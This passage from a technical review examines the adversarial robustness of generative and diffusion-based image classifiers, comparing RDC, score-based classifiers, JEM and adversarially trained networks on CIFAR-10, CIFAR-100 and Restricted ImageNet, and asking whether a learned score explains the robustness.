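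Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, looked for the cause of the difficulty. They used a flow model, an invertible network that turns an image into noise and gives the image's exact likelihood. Trained on likelihood alone, it classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Describing an image takes thousands of bits, and knowing which of the ten classes it belongs to saves at most 3.3 of them, so a model can almost ignore the label and still achieve nearly the same likelihood. Adding a classification loss raised accuracy to about 84% but made the likelihoods slightly worse.

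The group then let the classifier reject images with a low likelihood, and tested it with the boundary attack. This attack needs no gradients and starts from an image of another class, moving towards the original while the classifier stays wrong. On MNIST, with an ℓ2 limit of 1.5, it never produced an image that both fooled the classifier and passed the rejection test. Without rejection, attacks fooled the same classifiers at least 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack succeeded against both the classifier and the rejection test on every image, with an ℓ2 limit of only 0.13.

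The likelihoods of blended images help explain the difference. On MNIST, a blend of two digits was much less likely than a real digit. On CIFAR-10, blends of two photographs were on average slightly more likely than real photographs, and the rejection test rejected none of them. When Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black background of MNIST digits with pieces of CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy stayed at 98%, but blends became more likely than real images, as on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the problem comes from image detail unrelated to the class.

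They also proved that a generative model can be nearly perfect and still easy to attack. In their example, almost all images of class A lie in a thin shell around a ball, and a few lie inside the ball. Even fewer images of class B lie inside the ball. The model spreads class A's probability evenly over the shell and the ball together, so in high dimensions the ball gets almost none of it. With 3,072 dimensions and a shell 1% as thick as the ball's radius, the ball holds about one part in 19 trillion of the combined volume. The model therefore wrongly assigns the whole ball to class B. Because so few images lie there, the mistake barely affects the model's average fit. But nearly every image of class A is a short step from the ball, and that step raises the image's likelihood, so a rejection test can't catch the attack.

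Likelihoods can also be fragile. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, attacked the likelihood instead of the class. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 to a picture of a frog raised a flow model's negative log-likelihood score from 1.6 to 150, while an altered image of random noise scored 4.2.

### Energy-based and hybrid classifiers

An energy-based model assigns each image a number, called its energy, which is lower for more likely images. Du and Mordatch (2019) used such a model in *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* to assign each CIFAR-10 image to the class that gave it the lowest energy. Under a 20-step PGD attack, their model was more accurate than Mądry and colleagues' network for ℓ∞ changes above 13/255, but its accuracy without an attack was only 49.6%.

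Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, raised the accuracy to 92.9%. Their Joint Energy-based Model (JEM) starts from an ordinary classifier with a score f_y(x) for each class and reads those scores as a joint density,

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z,

where Z is an unknown constant. Dividing by p(x) cancels Z and gives back the usual softmax. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, and JEM uses this spare freedom to represent p(x).

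JEM's training combines the usual cross-entropy with a term that makes real images more likely and images generated by the model less likely. The model generates those images by taking many small gradient steps with added noise. Grathwohl and colleagues pointed out that this resembles adversarial training, which also uses gradient steps to produce images and trains the network to classify them correctly. They reported that JEM was more robust than an ordinary classifier.

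*Your ViT is Secretly a Hybrid Discriminative-Generative Diffusion Model* (Yang, Shih et al., 2022) introduces HybViT, which uses a diffusion model only during training. One network learns both to classify with cross-entropy and to remove noise with the usual denoising loss. At test time, it takes the image without added noise and outputs an ordinary softmax. HybViT reached 95.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and in the group's own PGD test it was about as robust as the same kind of network trained without the denoising loss. We can learn little about diffusion classifiers from these results, because HybViT never compares denoising errors under different classes.

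### Classifying with a learned score

The closest predecessor of the diffusion classifier is *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, by Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021). They trained a diffusion model with the class label as an extra input and picked the class that gave the image the highest likelihood, but they did not calculate the likelihood from denoising errors.

They used a differential equation instead. Noising moves images at random, but a smooth motion exists that gives the images the same distribution at every noise level. For noise of the form x + σε, the motion under class y follows

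dx/dσ = −σ ∇ log p_σ(x | y),

so it needs only the score. Starting from the clean image and following the equation to the highest noise level leads to a point x_T in what is nearly pure noise, whose density p_T is known. The likelihood of the clean image is then

log p(x | y) = log p_T(x_T) + ∫ div(v) dσ,

where v is the right-hand side of the equation. Its divergence, div(v), measures how fast neighbouring images move apart. Moving apart lowers their density, and the integral corrects for this.

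In the one-pixel example from the previous section, the classes have means +1 and −1 and variance 1, and the pixel has value 0.4. The equation moves the pixel to m + (0.4 − m)√(1 + σ²), where m is the class mean. At σ = 80, this is about −47 for the class with mean +1 and 111 for the class with mean −1. In noise with a standard deviation of 80, −47 is more probable, and the log-densities differ by 0.79. The integrals are equal for the two classes and cancel. As σ grows, the difference approaches 0.8, which matches the result from the weighted denoising errors.

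On CIFAR-10, the classifier reached 95.04% accuracy, close to the 95.42% of a comparable discriminative network. It also had better likelihoods than Fetaya and colleagues' flow model, at 3.11 bits per pixel value against 3.53, so good likelihoods and good accuracy were compatible after all.

The score-based classifier was not generally more robust than the discriminative network. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with blur, noise and other common corruptions, it averaged 76.24% accuracy and the discriminative network 74.42%. Without the noise corruptions, it averaged 75.71% and the discriminative network 80.21%. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that its advantage was limited to noise, which a model trained to remove noise would be expected to handle well.

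The classifier got every image wrong under PGD, with perturbation limits of either 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2. The test used only 216 images because one forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes. The researchers computed gradients through the whole differential equation and checked them against numerical estimates.

The score-based model correctly rated blends of two photographs as less likely than real photographs, so its failure was not the one that Fetaya and colleagues had found. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested two other explanations. Straight-line distance between images may be a useful measure for digits but a poor one for photographs. A robust generative classifier may also need to compress images into a short code, as ABS does, whereas the differential equation keeps all 3,072 dimensions.

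Chen and colleagues later compared three of these classifiers with their own in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ up to 8/255 | ℓ2 up to 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based generative classifier | 95.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| HybViT | 95.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| JEM | 92.90 | 8.20 | 26.37 | 0.05 |

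### What differs in the diffusion classifier

The score-based classifier reached 95% accuracy and strong likelihoods but showed no robustness when tested. A learned score that is good by those two measures is therefore not enough for robustness. Chen and colleagues' diffusion classifier, which also relies on a class-conditional diffusion model, kept 35.94% accuracy under the same ℓ∞ limit. The two methods differ in several ways, and neither paper tested those differences one at a time, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

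The most obvious difference is that the score-based classifier adds no noise to the image, while a diffusion classifier adds fresh noise at each level and averages the errors. The score-based classifier follows a single path from the attacked image, so a small change at the start can affect every later step. The diffusion classifier's noise and averaging may mask part of the attacker's pattern. The two calculations agree for an optimal denoiser, as in the one-pixel example, but may differ for a trained network.

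The two methods also differ in how they weight noise levels. The differential equation gives the model's likelihood, with no weights to choose. A diffusion classifier can use weights that don't correspond to the likelihood, and it usually does. The networks were also trained for different goals. Zimmermann and colleagues trained theirs to maximize likelihood, while Chen and colleagues used one that Karras and colleagues had trained to generate good pictures.

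Comparing denoising errors is not enough to make a classifier robust, because training can matter too. Chen and colleagues also trained a diffusion network with cross-entropy, so that its denoising errors would separate the classes directly. It reached 82.48% accuracy on test images but had 0% robust accuracy, and the pictures it generated looked like noise.

Plain PGD was enough to defeat the score-based classifier, whereas Chen and colleagues tested the diffusion classifier with AutoAttack, which is usually stronger. The diffusion classifier therefore probably didn't do better because the attack was weaker, unless its gradients are less useful to an attacker than the score-based classifier's, which Zimmermann and colleagues had checked.

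## How robust are diffusion classifiers under attack?

In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen and colleagues tested a plain diffusion classifier and the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC), which slightly changes each image before classifying it so that the diffusion model can denoise it with less error. The plain classifier lost most of its accuracy under the standard ℓ∞ attack, but RDC kept most of its accuracy under every attack in the main comparison, including one that defeats nearly all adversarially trained networks.

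### The main results on CIFAR-10

Both classifiers use diffusion models trained without adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues tested them on only 512 random images from the 10,000-image CIFAR-10 test set, because running AutoAttack on a diffusion classifier takes a lot of computation. They ran AutoAttack under the standard ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits, and 100 steps of StAdv, which bends the picture. AutoAttack works on the plain classifier without modification, but for RDC they combined it with BPDA, computing gradients as if RDC's first step left the image unchanged.

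The strongest competitors were two copies of WideResNet-70-16, a large convolutional network, one adversarially trained on ℓ∞ perturbations and the other on ℓ2 perturbations. Perceptual adversarial training instead limits perturbations by how different two images look, as measured by a neural network. DiffPure, the standard example of diffusion purification, adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

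| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ up to 8/255 | ℓ2 up to 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 | 93.55 |
| RDC | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 |
| RDC's first step, then an ordinary network | 87.89 | 71.68 | 75.00 | 87.50 |
| DiffPure | 90.97 | 44.53 | 72.65 | 12.89 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 95.90 | 53.32 | 84.77 | 5.08 |
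| Perceptual adversarial training | 75.59 | 47.07 | 64.06 | 39.65 |

Under the ℓ∞ limit, the plain diffusion classifier classified 184 of the 512 images correctly. This was far more than any earlier generative classifier in the comparison, but only about half as many as the ℓ∞-trained network. The ℓ2-trained network also did better than the diffusion classifier, although its training included no ℓ∞ perturbations.

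The plain classifier did much better under the ℓ2 limit, where it beat the ℓ∞-trained network but not the ℓ2-trained one. This may be partly because the ℓ2 limit allows less change overall.

RDC's accuracy was 4.77 points higher than that of the ℓ∞-trained network under the ℓ∞ limit, but 3.5 points lower on unaltered images. DiffPure's accuracy of 44.53% is well below the 71.29% that its designers reported, because Chen and colleagues attacked it with exact gradients. *ADBM* (2024) argues that even this attack was insufficient, so the true figure may be lower.

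### Unseen threat models

An unseen threat model is a kind of perturbation that a defence was not trained or designed to handle. Adversarially trained networks often do badly against these. The ℓ2-trained network's accuracy falls from 84.77% under ℓ2 attacks to 53.32% under ℓ∞ attacks, and StAdv attacks defeat both the ℓ2-trained and ℓ∞-trained networks almost completely.

The ℓ∞-trained network's result under ℓ2 attacks is nearly the same on more images. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, report 69.78% for what appears to be the same network, compared with 69.73% on the 512 images. They also trained ℓ∞ networks to imitate the internal activations of a diffusion model. The best of these reached 73.68% under ℓ2 attacks, still about eight points below RDC's 82.03%.

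The StAdv results need more caution. StAdv fools undefended networks nearly every time, but the plain diffusion classifier's accuracy was the same with and without the attack. Under attack, RDC misclassified about two more images out of 512, and so did the ordinary network behind RDC's first step. Either bent pictures pose almost no difficulty for these classifiers, or the attack failed to find the displacements that would have fooled them. Testing larger displacements would help settle this, since any classifier must eventually fail as the picture bends further.

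Chen and colleagues highlight average accuracy over the three attacks (ℓ∞, ℓ2 and StAdv), where RDC leads every adversarially trained network by more than 30 percentage points. Most of that lead comes from StAdv. On the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks alone, RDC averages 78.85% and the ℓ∞-trained network averages 70.32%. Leaving out StAdv also lowers the plain diffusion classifier's average from 68.81% to about 56.4%, below four of the five adversarially trained networks in the paper.

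Average accuracy can also overstate robustness, because an attacker can choose whichever perturbation works on a given image. A classifier's accuracy against such an attacker is at most its lowest figure in the table, which is 75.67% for RDC, 39.65% for perceptual adversarial training and 2.93% for the ℓ∞-trained network. RDC has a large lead by this measure, if its own figures are accurate.

### Likelihood maximization

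Chen and colleagues introduced likelihood maximization, the first step of RDC, after finding that their trained diffusion model had a much larger denoising error on adversarial examples than an optimal model would have. They suggest that either the model's density estimate was poor around those images or the ELBO was far below the true log-likelihood there.

An obvious remedy is to move the image to a nearby point where the denoising error under the true class is lower. But the classifier does not know the true class. Likelihood maximization therefore lowers the unconditional denoising error, which is the error the model makes when it receives no class label:

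minimize L(x̂) subject to ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

Here x is the image the classifier receives, x̂ is the adjusted image, and L is the weighted denoising error computed without a label. With the ELBO weights, lowering L raises a lower bound on log p(x̂), hence the name.

1. Pick one noise level at random, add one random draw of noise to the current image, and denoise it without a label.
2. Compute the gradient of the squared error with respect to every pixel value, and scale it so that its absolute values add up to 1.
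3. Subtract the scaled gradient from a running total, so that directions that recur from step to step build up.
4. Move the image along the running total, and clip any pixel value that is now more than 8/255 from its value in x.
5. Repeat from step 1 until the image has moved five times, then compare the denoising errors of the adjusted image under each class.

Moving the input towards more probable images is much like PGD, except that the defender runs it, and does so to lower the loss. Chen and colleagues expect this to help because an adversarial example usually lies close to a real image of the true class, so making the image more probable in general should also make it more probable under that class.

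The defender's budget of 8/255 equals the attacker's ℓ∞ limit, so the step could in principle undo an ℓ∞ attack exactly, but it could also double the total change to 16/255. When Chen and colleagues tried different budgets on 100 test images, robust accuracy first rose and then fell as the budget grew. A small budget leaves the image in the region where the attacker put it, while a large one can turn it into an image of another class. They ran this test with ℓ∞ attacks of up to 8/255, so the ℓ∞ threat model influenced RDC's design, although not its training.

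### Where the ℓ∞ robustness comes from

Chen and colleagues also varied the two parts of RDC separately. In one variant, likelihood maximization averages the error over all noise levels at every step instead of picking one level at random. They also trained a faster diffusion network to imitate the original while predicting the noise for all ten classes at once. The 75.67% in the main comparison was measured with this faster network.

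| Classifier | Likelihood maximization | No attack | ℓ∞ up to 8/255 | ℓ2 up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | All noise levels | 95.04 | 2.34 | 12.5 |
| Ordinary network | One random level | 87.89 | 71.68 | 75.00 |
| Diffusion classifier | None | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 |
| Diffusion classifier | All noise levels | 93.16 | 73.24 | 80.27 |
| Diffusion classifier | One random level | 88.18 | 80.07 | 84.76 |
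| Diffusion classifier, faster network | One random level | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 |

Most of RDC's ℓ∞ robustness comes from likelihood maximization, which raises accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks from 35.94% to 80.07% with the original diffusion network. With the faster network, running it for one step instead of five still gives 69.92%. Likelihood maximization matters much less under ℓ2 attacks, because the plain diffusion classifier already reaches 76.95%.

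An ordinary network does nearly as well when the same step is applied first, reaching 71.68%. Classifying by denoising errors therefore adds only about eight points with the original diffusion network and four with the faster one. This casts some doubt on the view that RDC is robust because it is a generative classifier.

By contrast, the version that averages over all noise levels leaves the ordinary network with robustness of only 2.34% but gives the diffusion classifier 73.24%. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Likelihood maximization makes an image more probable under the diffusion model, which should help a classifier built on that model more than one trained separately. Picking a noise level at random also smooths out small irregularities in the classifier's response that attacks would otherwise exploit.

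The all-levels version has less randomness that could disrupt an attack, so its 73.24% may be more trustworthy than the higher 80.07%. It keeps 93.16% accuracy on unaltered images.

Another experiment suggests that the diffusion classifier itself adds robustness. Chen and colleagues replaced likelihood maximization with DiffPure's cleaning step. After cleaning, accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks was 53.52% with an ordinary network and 69.92% with the diffusion classifier. The 53.52% is higher than DiffPure's 44.53% in the main comparison, apparently because the attack was different, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

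The diffusion classifier also needs many noise levels to be robust. In a test on 100 images, using far fewer levels barely changed accuracy on unaltered images but clearly lowered robust accuracy. Chen and colleagues think this happens because the errors at only a few levels don't approximate the likelihood closely. A diffusion classifier sped up this way can therefore stay accurate on unaltered images but be much easier to attack.

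### Sampling error and the smaller tests

A test on 512 images gives only an estimate of accuracy on the full test set. If a classifier gets a share p of n random images right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 75.67% of 512 images, the margin is ±3.7 percentage points, or about 72.0% to 79.4%. (No whole number of images out of 512 gives exactly 75.67%, but 387 gives 75.59% and 388 gives 75.78%, so the discrepancy is negligible.) The margin accounts only for chance in which images were sampled, not for the possibility that a stronger attack would have fooled the classifier on more of them.

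RDC's lead of 4.77 points over the ℓ∞-trained network, or about 24 of the 512 images, is probably real, as far as these attacks can measure it. Both classifiers were tested on the same images, which usually makes a comparison more precise. With separate random samples, the margin of error on the difference would be ±5.4 points, and the lead could be due to chance. With the same images, the lead is statistically significant at the 5% level if the two classifiers' results differed on fewer than about 150 of them, but Chen and colleagues do not report that number. The ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy on the full test set, which Huang and colleagues list as 70.69%, is also below RDC's range.

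Chen and colleagues ran two smaller tests on other datasets. On CIFAR-100 they used 128 random images and the same ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| Classifier, CIFAR-100 | No attack | ℓ∞ up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier | 79.69 | 39.06 |
| RDC | 80.47 | 53.12 |
| DiffPure | 39.06 | 7.81 |
| Best adversarially trained network in the comparison | 75.22 | 42.67 |

With only 128 images, the margin of error on RDC's 53.12% is ±8.6 points. The figures for the adversarially trained network match its published results on the full test set, so Chen and colleagues probably did not run it on the same 128 images. The network's 42.67% is just below RDC's range, which starts at about 44.5%.

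The plain diffusion classifier scored slightly higher under attack on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. Adversarially trained networks do far worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The diffusion classifier's result may be partly due to chance, since its margin of error is ±8.4 points, or the attack may have been less effective with a hundred classes.

The other test used 256 images from Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones. The ℓ∞ limit was 4/255, the usual one for ImageNet. RDC's accuracy was 87.50% without an attack and 58.40% with one, while the best adversarially trained network reached 86.72% and 56.64%. The gap under attack is only four or five images, and the margin of error on RDC's figure is ±6.0 points, so this test does not show that RDC is more robust.

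RDC was at a disadvantage in this test because it scored each broad class using only the first of its original classes, while the other classifiers averaged their scores over all of them.

### Today's adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training has improved since the network in Chen and colleagues' comparison was trained. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Huang and colleagues note that the leaderboard excludes defences that make random choices or run an optimisation while classifying, because adaptive attacks often break them and they are harder to test reliably. RDC does both, so it is ineligible, as is a plain diffusion classifier that uses random noise.

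The most robust CIFAR-10 network that *VanillaBench* found on the leaderboard under the ℓ∞ limit has 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% without an attack. (A chart caption in *VanillaBench* gives 64% as the top of the range, but 75.28% matches the network's original paper.) That paper, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard et al., 2024), modified a network after adversarial training. Its method replaces each internal value that is close to its average with the average, which removes small variations that an attacker could use.

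A value replaced in this way also passes no gradient back, which might hinder AutoAttack's gradient-based searches, so the previous record of 73.71% is a safer reference. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues adversarially trained a large vision transformer, ViT-L/2, and reached 74.97% without any such modification, and 95.76% on unaltered images.

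The table compares RDC with both methods, in per cent. The margins for RDC reflect its small samples.

| Test | RDC | MeanSparse | ViT-L/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ up to 8/255 | 75.67 ± 3.7 | 75.28 | 74.97 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 up to 0.5 | 82.03 ± 3.3 | 87.28 | 86.06 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ up to 8/255 | 53.12 ± 8.6 | 44.78 | 44.07 |

On CIFAR-10, RDC no longer leads under the ℓ∞ limit, because its difference from both networks is far smaller than the sampling error. Under the ℓ2 limit, both networks are more robust than RDC. RDC is also less accurate than either network on unaltered images and needs far more computation per image. On CIFAR-100, RDC is still ahead, but MeanSparse's 44.78% falls just inside RDC's error range.

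RDC's remaining advantage is that one classifier handles several kinds of perturbation. It uses the same model and settings for both limits in the first two rows, while the adversarially trained results come from networks trained separately for each limit. When the perturbations are known in advance, adversarial training now gives equal or better robustness on CIFAR-10 with much less computation. RDC is more attractive when they are not known, though much of the evidence for this comes from StAdv.

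The leading adversarially trained networks also rely on diffusion models, because they learn from images that a diffusion model generated. This can improve robustness considerably, even though the diffusion model takes no part in the final classification. When Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on only the original CIFAR-10 images, it reached 56.85% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. Training it on only generated images raised this to 73.56%.

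### Later variants

RDC needs so much computation that others looked for smaller designs. In *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness*, Mei, Dong and Xu (2024) gave each class a fixed label image, a pattern of coloured noise. They made the patterns orthogonal so that no two resemble each other. They then trained a small diffusion model to turn a photograph into the label image of its class in four steps. To classify a new photograph, the method runs these steps and picks the class whose label image is closest to the result.

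Training also pushes the result away from the nearest wrong label image. The method never compares denoising errors under different classes, so it is not a diffusion classifier in the usual sense, and its results provide little evidence about whether that comparison is robust.

The network has 9.39 million weights, about a twelfth as many as Mei and colleagues list for RDC, so they could test it on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Without adversarial training, its accuracy was 85.9% on unaltered images, 84.8% under 20 steps of PGD with the usual ℓ∞ limit, and 59.9% under AutoAttack.

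The 25-point gap between two attacks with the same limit suggests that PGD's gradients were misleading. Using 200 steps and averaging over 20 random draws did not help PGD, which still left accuracy at 84.70%. Accuracy under PGD also stayed fairly stable as the limit rose to 20/255, a symptom of obfuscated gradients. The 59.9% accuracy is therefore the more meaningful result, and a stronger attack might lower it further.

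That figure is higher than the 52.5% of the best adversarially trained network in Mei and colleagues' own comparison, but well below the leaders on RobustBench. A larger version, trained without the penalty for resembling a wrong-label image, reached 68.9% under AutoAttack. The method did worse on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 17.7%, while an adversarially trained network in the same comparison reached 27.2%.

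Huang and colleagues tried a simpler approach, training a linear classifier on the internal activations of a frozen diffusion model. They kept the added noise fixed so that randomness could not disrupt the attack. This classifier resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but it still needed adversarial training to reach competitive robustness. They also adversarially trained part of the diffusion model together with a classifier, which achieved 55.76% accuracy under AutoAttack, far below the best ordinary networks. Other researchers have kept the comparison of denoising errors but changed the model. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024), for example, uses a version of Stable Diffusion trained further for classification.

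None of these results confirms RDC's own numbers, which come from attacks that its designers chose and ran. Mei and colleagues list RDC at 93.16% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.24% under attack. These figures exactly match those that Chen and colleagues published for the all-levels version, and the column for a second attack is blank, so this does not appear to be a new test. Huang and colleagues cite RDC's robustness without measuring it. A non-exhaustive search for independent re-tests from 2025 and 2026 found none.

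## Does the learned score explain the robustness?

Chen and colleagues attribute their classifier's robustness to the diffusion model having learned the score across the whole space of images. They therefore expect the model to give accurate class probabilities even for slightly altered images, on which discriminative networks are unreliable. Much of this argument holds exactly for an ideal diffusion model, but the experiments on trained models support only part of it.

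### Training on noisy images

Training an ordinary classifier on photographs doesn't determine how it should respond to a photograph with a faint unnatural pattern added. Even random noise can make such a classifier fail. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (Vaeth, 2025) tested one that labels CelebA celebrity portraits as female or not and had not been trained on noisy images. Its accuracy fell to chance less than a quarter of the way through the noising process.

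Diffusion training, by contrast, defines a correct output for every possible input, including adversarial examples. That output is the average clean image given the noisy input, E[x | x_t], which always exists because normally distributed noise can turn an image into any other array of pixel values, however rarely. If the network has learned this average well, the training data determine its output even for inputs far from that data.

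Training covers attacked images well only at high noise levels. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, which diffusion models commonly use, the largest perturbation under the standard ℓ∞ limit moves a CIFAR-10 image an ℓ2 distance of about 3.5. Someone who knew the perturbation could tell noisy copies of the attacked image from noisy copies of the original more than 99.9% of the time with noise of σ = 0.5, but only 69% of the time with σ = 3.5. At low noise, the network therefore receives inputs unlike those in its training, and its accuracy there depends on how well it generalizes.

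### The gradient that an attacker follows

The gradient of a classifier that applies Bayes' theorem to exact densities has a simple form in terms of the class scores, where the score of class y is s_y(x) = ∇ log p(x | y).

1. Bayes' theorem gives log p(y | x) = log p(x | y) + log p(y) − log p(x).
2. The prior p(y) doesn't depend on the image, so the gradient is s_y(x) − ∇ log p(x).
3. Since p(x) = Σ p(y′) p(x | y′), the gradient of log p(x) is Σ p(y′) p(x | y′) s_y′(x) / p(x). By Bayes' theorem again, this equals Σ p(y′ | x) s_y′(x).

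The result is

∇ log p(y | x) = s_y(x) − Σ p(y′ | x) s_y′(x),

the score of class y minus the average of all class scores, weighted by their posterior probabilities. With two classes it reduces to (1 − p(y | x)) · (s_y − s_y′), so only the difference between the two scores matters.

In the one-pixel example with class means of +1 and −1, the class scores at a pixel value of 0.4 are +0.6 and −1.4, and the posterior probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31. The weighted average of the scores is −0.02, so the gradient for the first class is 0.62. An attacker can lower that class's probability by moving the pixel towards −1.

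The same holds for images. A change that lowers the image's probability by the same factor under every class doesn't affect the classification, because the factor cancels in the formula. To succeed, an attack has to make the image more probable under another class relative to the true one. This is the strongest argument for the score-based explanation, but the formula gives only the direction of the attack, not how far the image has to move.

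### Gradients that look meaningful to people

When displayed as an image, the gradient of an ordinary network looks like noise, while that of an adversarially trained network often shows the object's outline. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) use the formula to explain this in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. If cats and dogs appear in front of varied backgrounds unrelated to the class, every class score contains the same background part d. This part contributes d − Σ p(y′ | x) d = 0 to the gradient because the probabilities add up to 1. The gradient of an exact Bayes classifier is therefore zero on the background and highlights only what distinguishes cats from dogs.

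They also prove that, for very small perturbations, a classifier's gradient points along the set of realistic images exactly when the classifier hardly responds to changes that lead away from that set.

Srinivas and colleagues tested this on real networks by training CIFAR-10 classifiers with several methods, including adversarial training and random noise, at varying strengths. They compared each classifier's gradients with the score from a diffusion model, using a measure of how alike two pictures look to people. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked, and then fell when the training was so strong that accuracy dropped. This links robustness to score-like gradients, but all of these classifiers were discriminative, so the experiment doesn't show that a learned score makes a classifier robust.

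Ordinary classifiers can also have such gradients. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, trained ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with added random noise, then generated pictures by following the classifiers' gradients. With the strongest noise, the pictures included recognizable cars, birds and ships. With a third as much noise, the objects were hard to make out, although the classifiers had almost the same accuracy on unaltered images.

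### The optimal diffusion classifier

Chen and colleagues also worked out what a perfect diffusion classifier would do for a finite set of images. The denoiser with the smallest possible error under class y is

D(x_t; σ, y) = Σ s_i x_i, with s_i proportional to exp(−‖x_t − x_i‖² / 2σ²),

where the sum runs over the images x_i of that class and the weights s_i add up to 1. The denoiser returns an average of the known images, giving more weight to those near the noisy input.

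At low noise, almost all the weight falls on the known image nearest to x, so the denoising error is the squared distance to that image. At high noise, all images of the class count about equally, so the error is the squared distance to their mean. Low noise levels count most in the total, so the classifier mostly picks the class that contains the nearest image, which makes it a soft version of the nearest-neighbour rule.

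This classifier had 100% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to either 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2. Chen and colleagues took this as support for their view that an accurate density leads to robust classification. But they had built the classifier from the test images as well as the training images, so when an attacker alters a test image, the unaltered original is still among the known images of the correct class and is usually the nearest one.

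The result then follows almost entirely from the distances between images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) reports that in CIFAR-10 the smallest ℓ∞ distance between a test image and a training image of another class is 0.220, and the smallest between training images of different classes is 0.212. An attack of 8/255 moves an image by at most 0.031, so an attacked test image stays at least 0.189 away from every training image of another class. If test images of different classes are similarly far apart, a nearest-neighbour rule using ℓ∞ distance would withstand every such attack.

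The optimal diffusion classifier compares ℓ2 distances, so these figures don't strictly prove its robustness. Let z be the difference between an image of another class and the original. A perturbation δ brings the attacked image closer to the other image than to the original only if δ · z > ‖z‖²/2. No value in δ exceeds 8/255 in magnitude, so δ · z is at most 8/255 times the sum of the absolute values in z. The attack must therefore fail if the two images' pixel values differ by more than 16/255 on average, which is almost always true of photographs of different things.

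Yang and colleagues proved a general version of this point. If the classes lie at least 2r apart, choosing the nearest class is perfectly accurate and withstands any perturbation smaller than r. Their proof doesn't involve a diffusion model or a score. The 100% therefore shows that accurate and robust classification of these images is possible, but it is weak evidence about a trained network that has never seen the test images. The training image nearest to a new photograph often belongs to a different class.

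### The same network with different training

Better evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who tried several ways of training the faster network used in RDC, a design they called multi-head diffusion.

One of these runs produced the cross-entropy network mentioned earlier, which had 82.48% test accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Like any diffusion classifier, it added random noise and compared denoising errors. Those two steps are therefore not enough for robustness, and learning to denoise seems to matter.

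Chen and colleagues suggest that a network has to find robust features to remove noise, while a network trained with cross-entropy can use any features that separate the classes. They also write that they don't understand why the change had such a drastic effect. The comparison is imperfect because this network overfitted its training images, classifying 91.79% of them correctly, and was less accurate than the usual diffusion classifier even without an attack.

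Huang and colleagues tested whether noisy inputs alone would give similar benefits. They trained part of a diffusion network to classify noisy images instead of denoising them, then adversarially trained a second network to match its internal activations. The second network reached 62.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 64.09% when the activations came from a real diffusion model and 63.35% when the same adversarial training was used without matching activations. These differences are small and concern adversarially trained networks, but they suggest that a network learns something from denoising that it doesn't learn from classifying noisy images.

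The features that a diffusion model learns may not be very robust by themselves, though. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) trained small classifiers on the activations of a frozen diffusion model that had learned without labels. One was 73% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 56% accurate under AutoAttack. But its accuracy was only 44.38% under one of AutoAttack's component attacks, so the 56% can't be a reliable estimate. Huang and colleagues found that the robustness of such classifiers drops substantially when the attack averages its gradients over many noise draws.

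Another of Chen and colleagues' training runs is harder to reconcile with the score-based explanation. They trained the multi-head network from scratch to remove noise in the usual way. Its training and validation losses were almost identical to the original network's, and so was its picture quality, with an FID of 3.13 against 3.14 (FID measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones). But it reached only about 60% accuracy as a classifier, while the original reached more than 90%.

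The multi-head network made nearly the same prediction for every class, with a cosine similarity above 0.98. Exaggerating the difference between its predictions with and without a label did not help, which suggests the differences were wrong as well as small. Training the network to imitate the original, as in the version used in RDC, solved the problem.

### Why differences between class scores matter most

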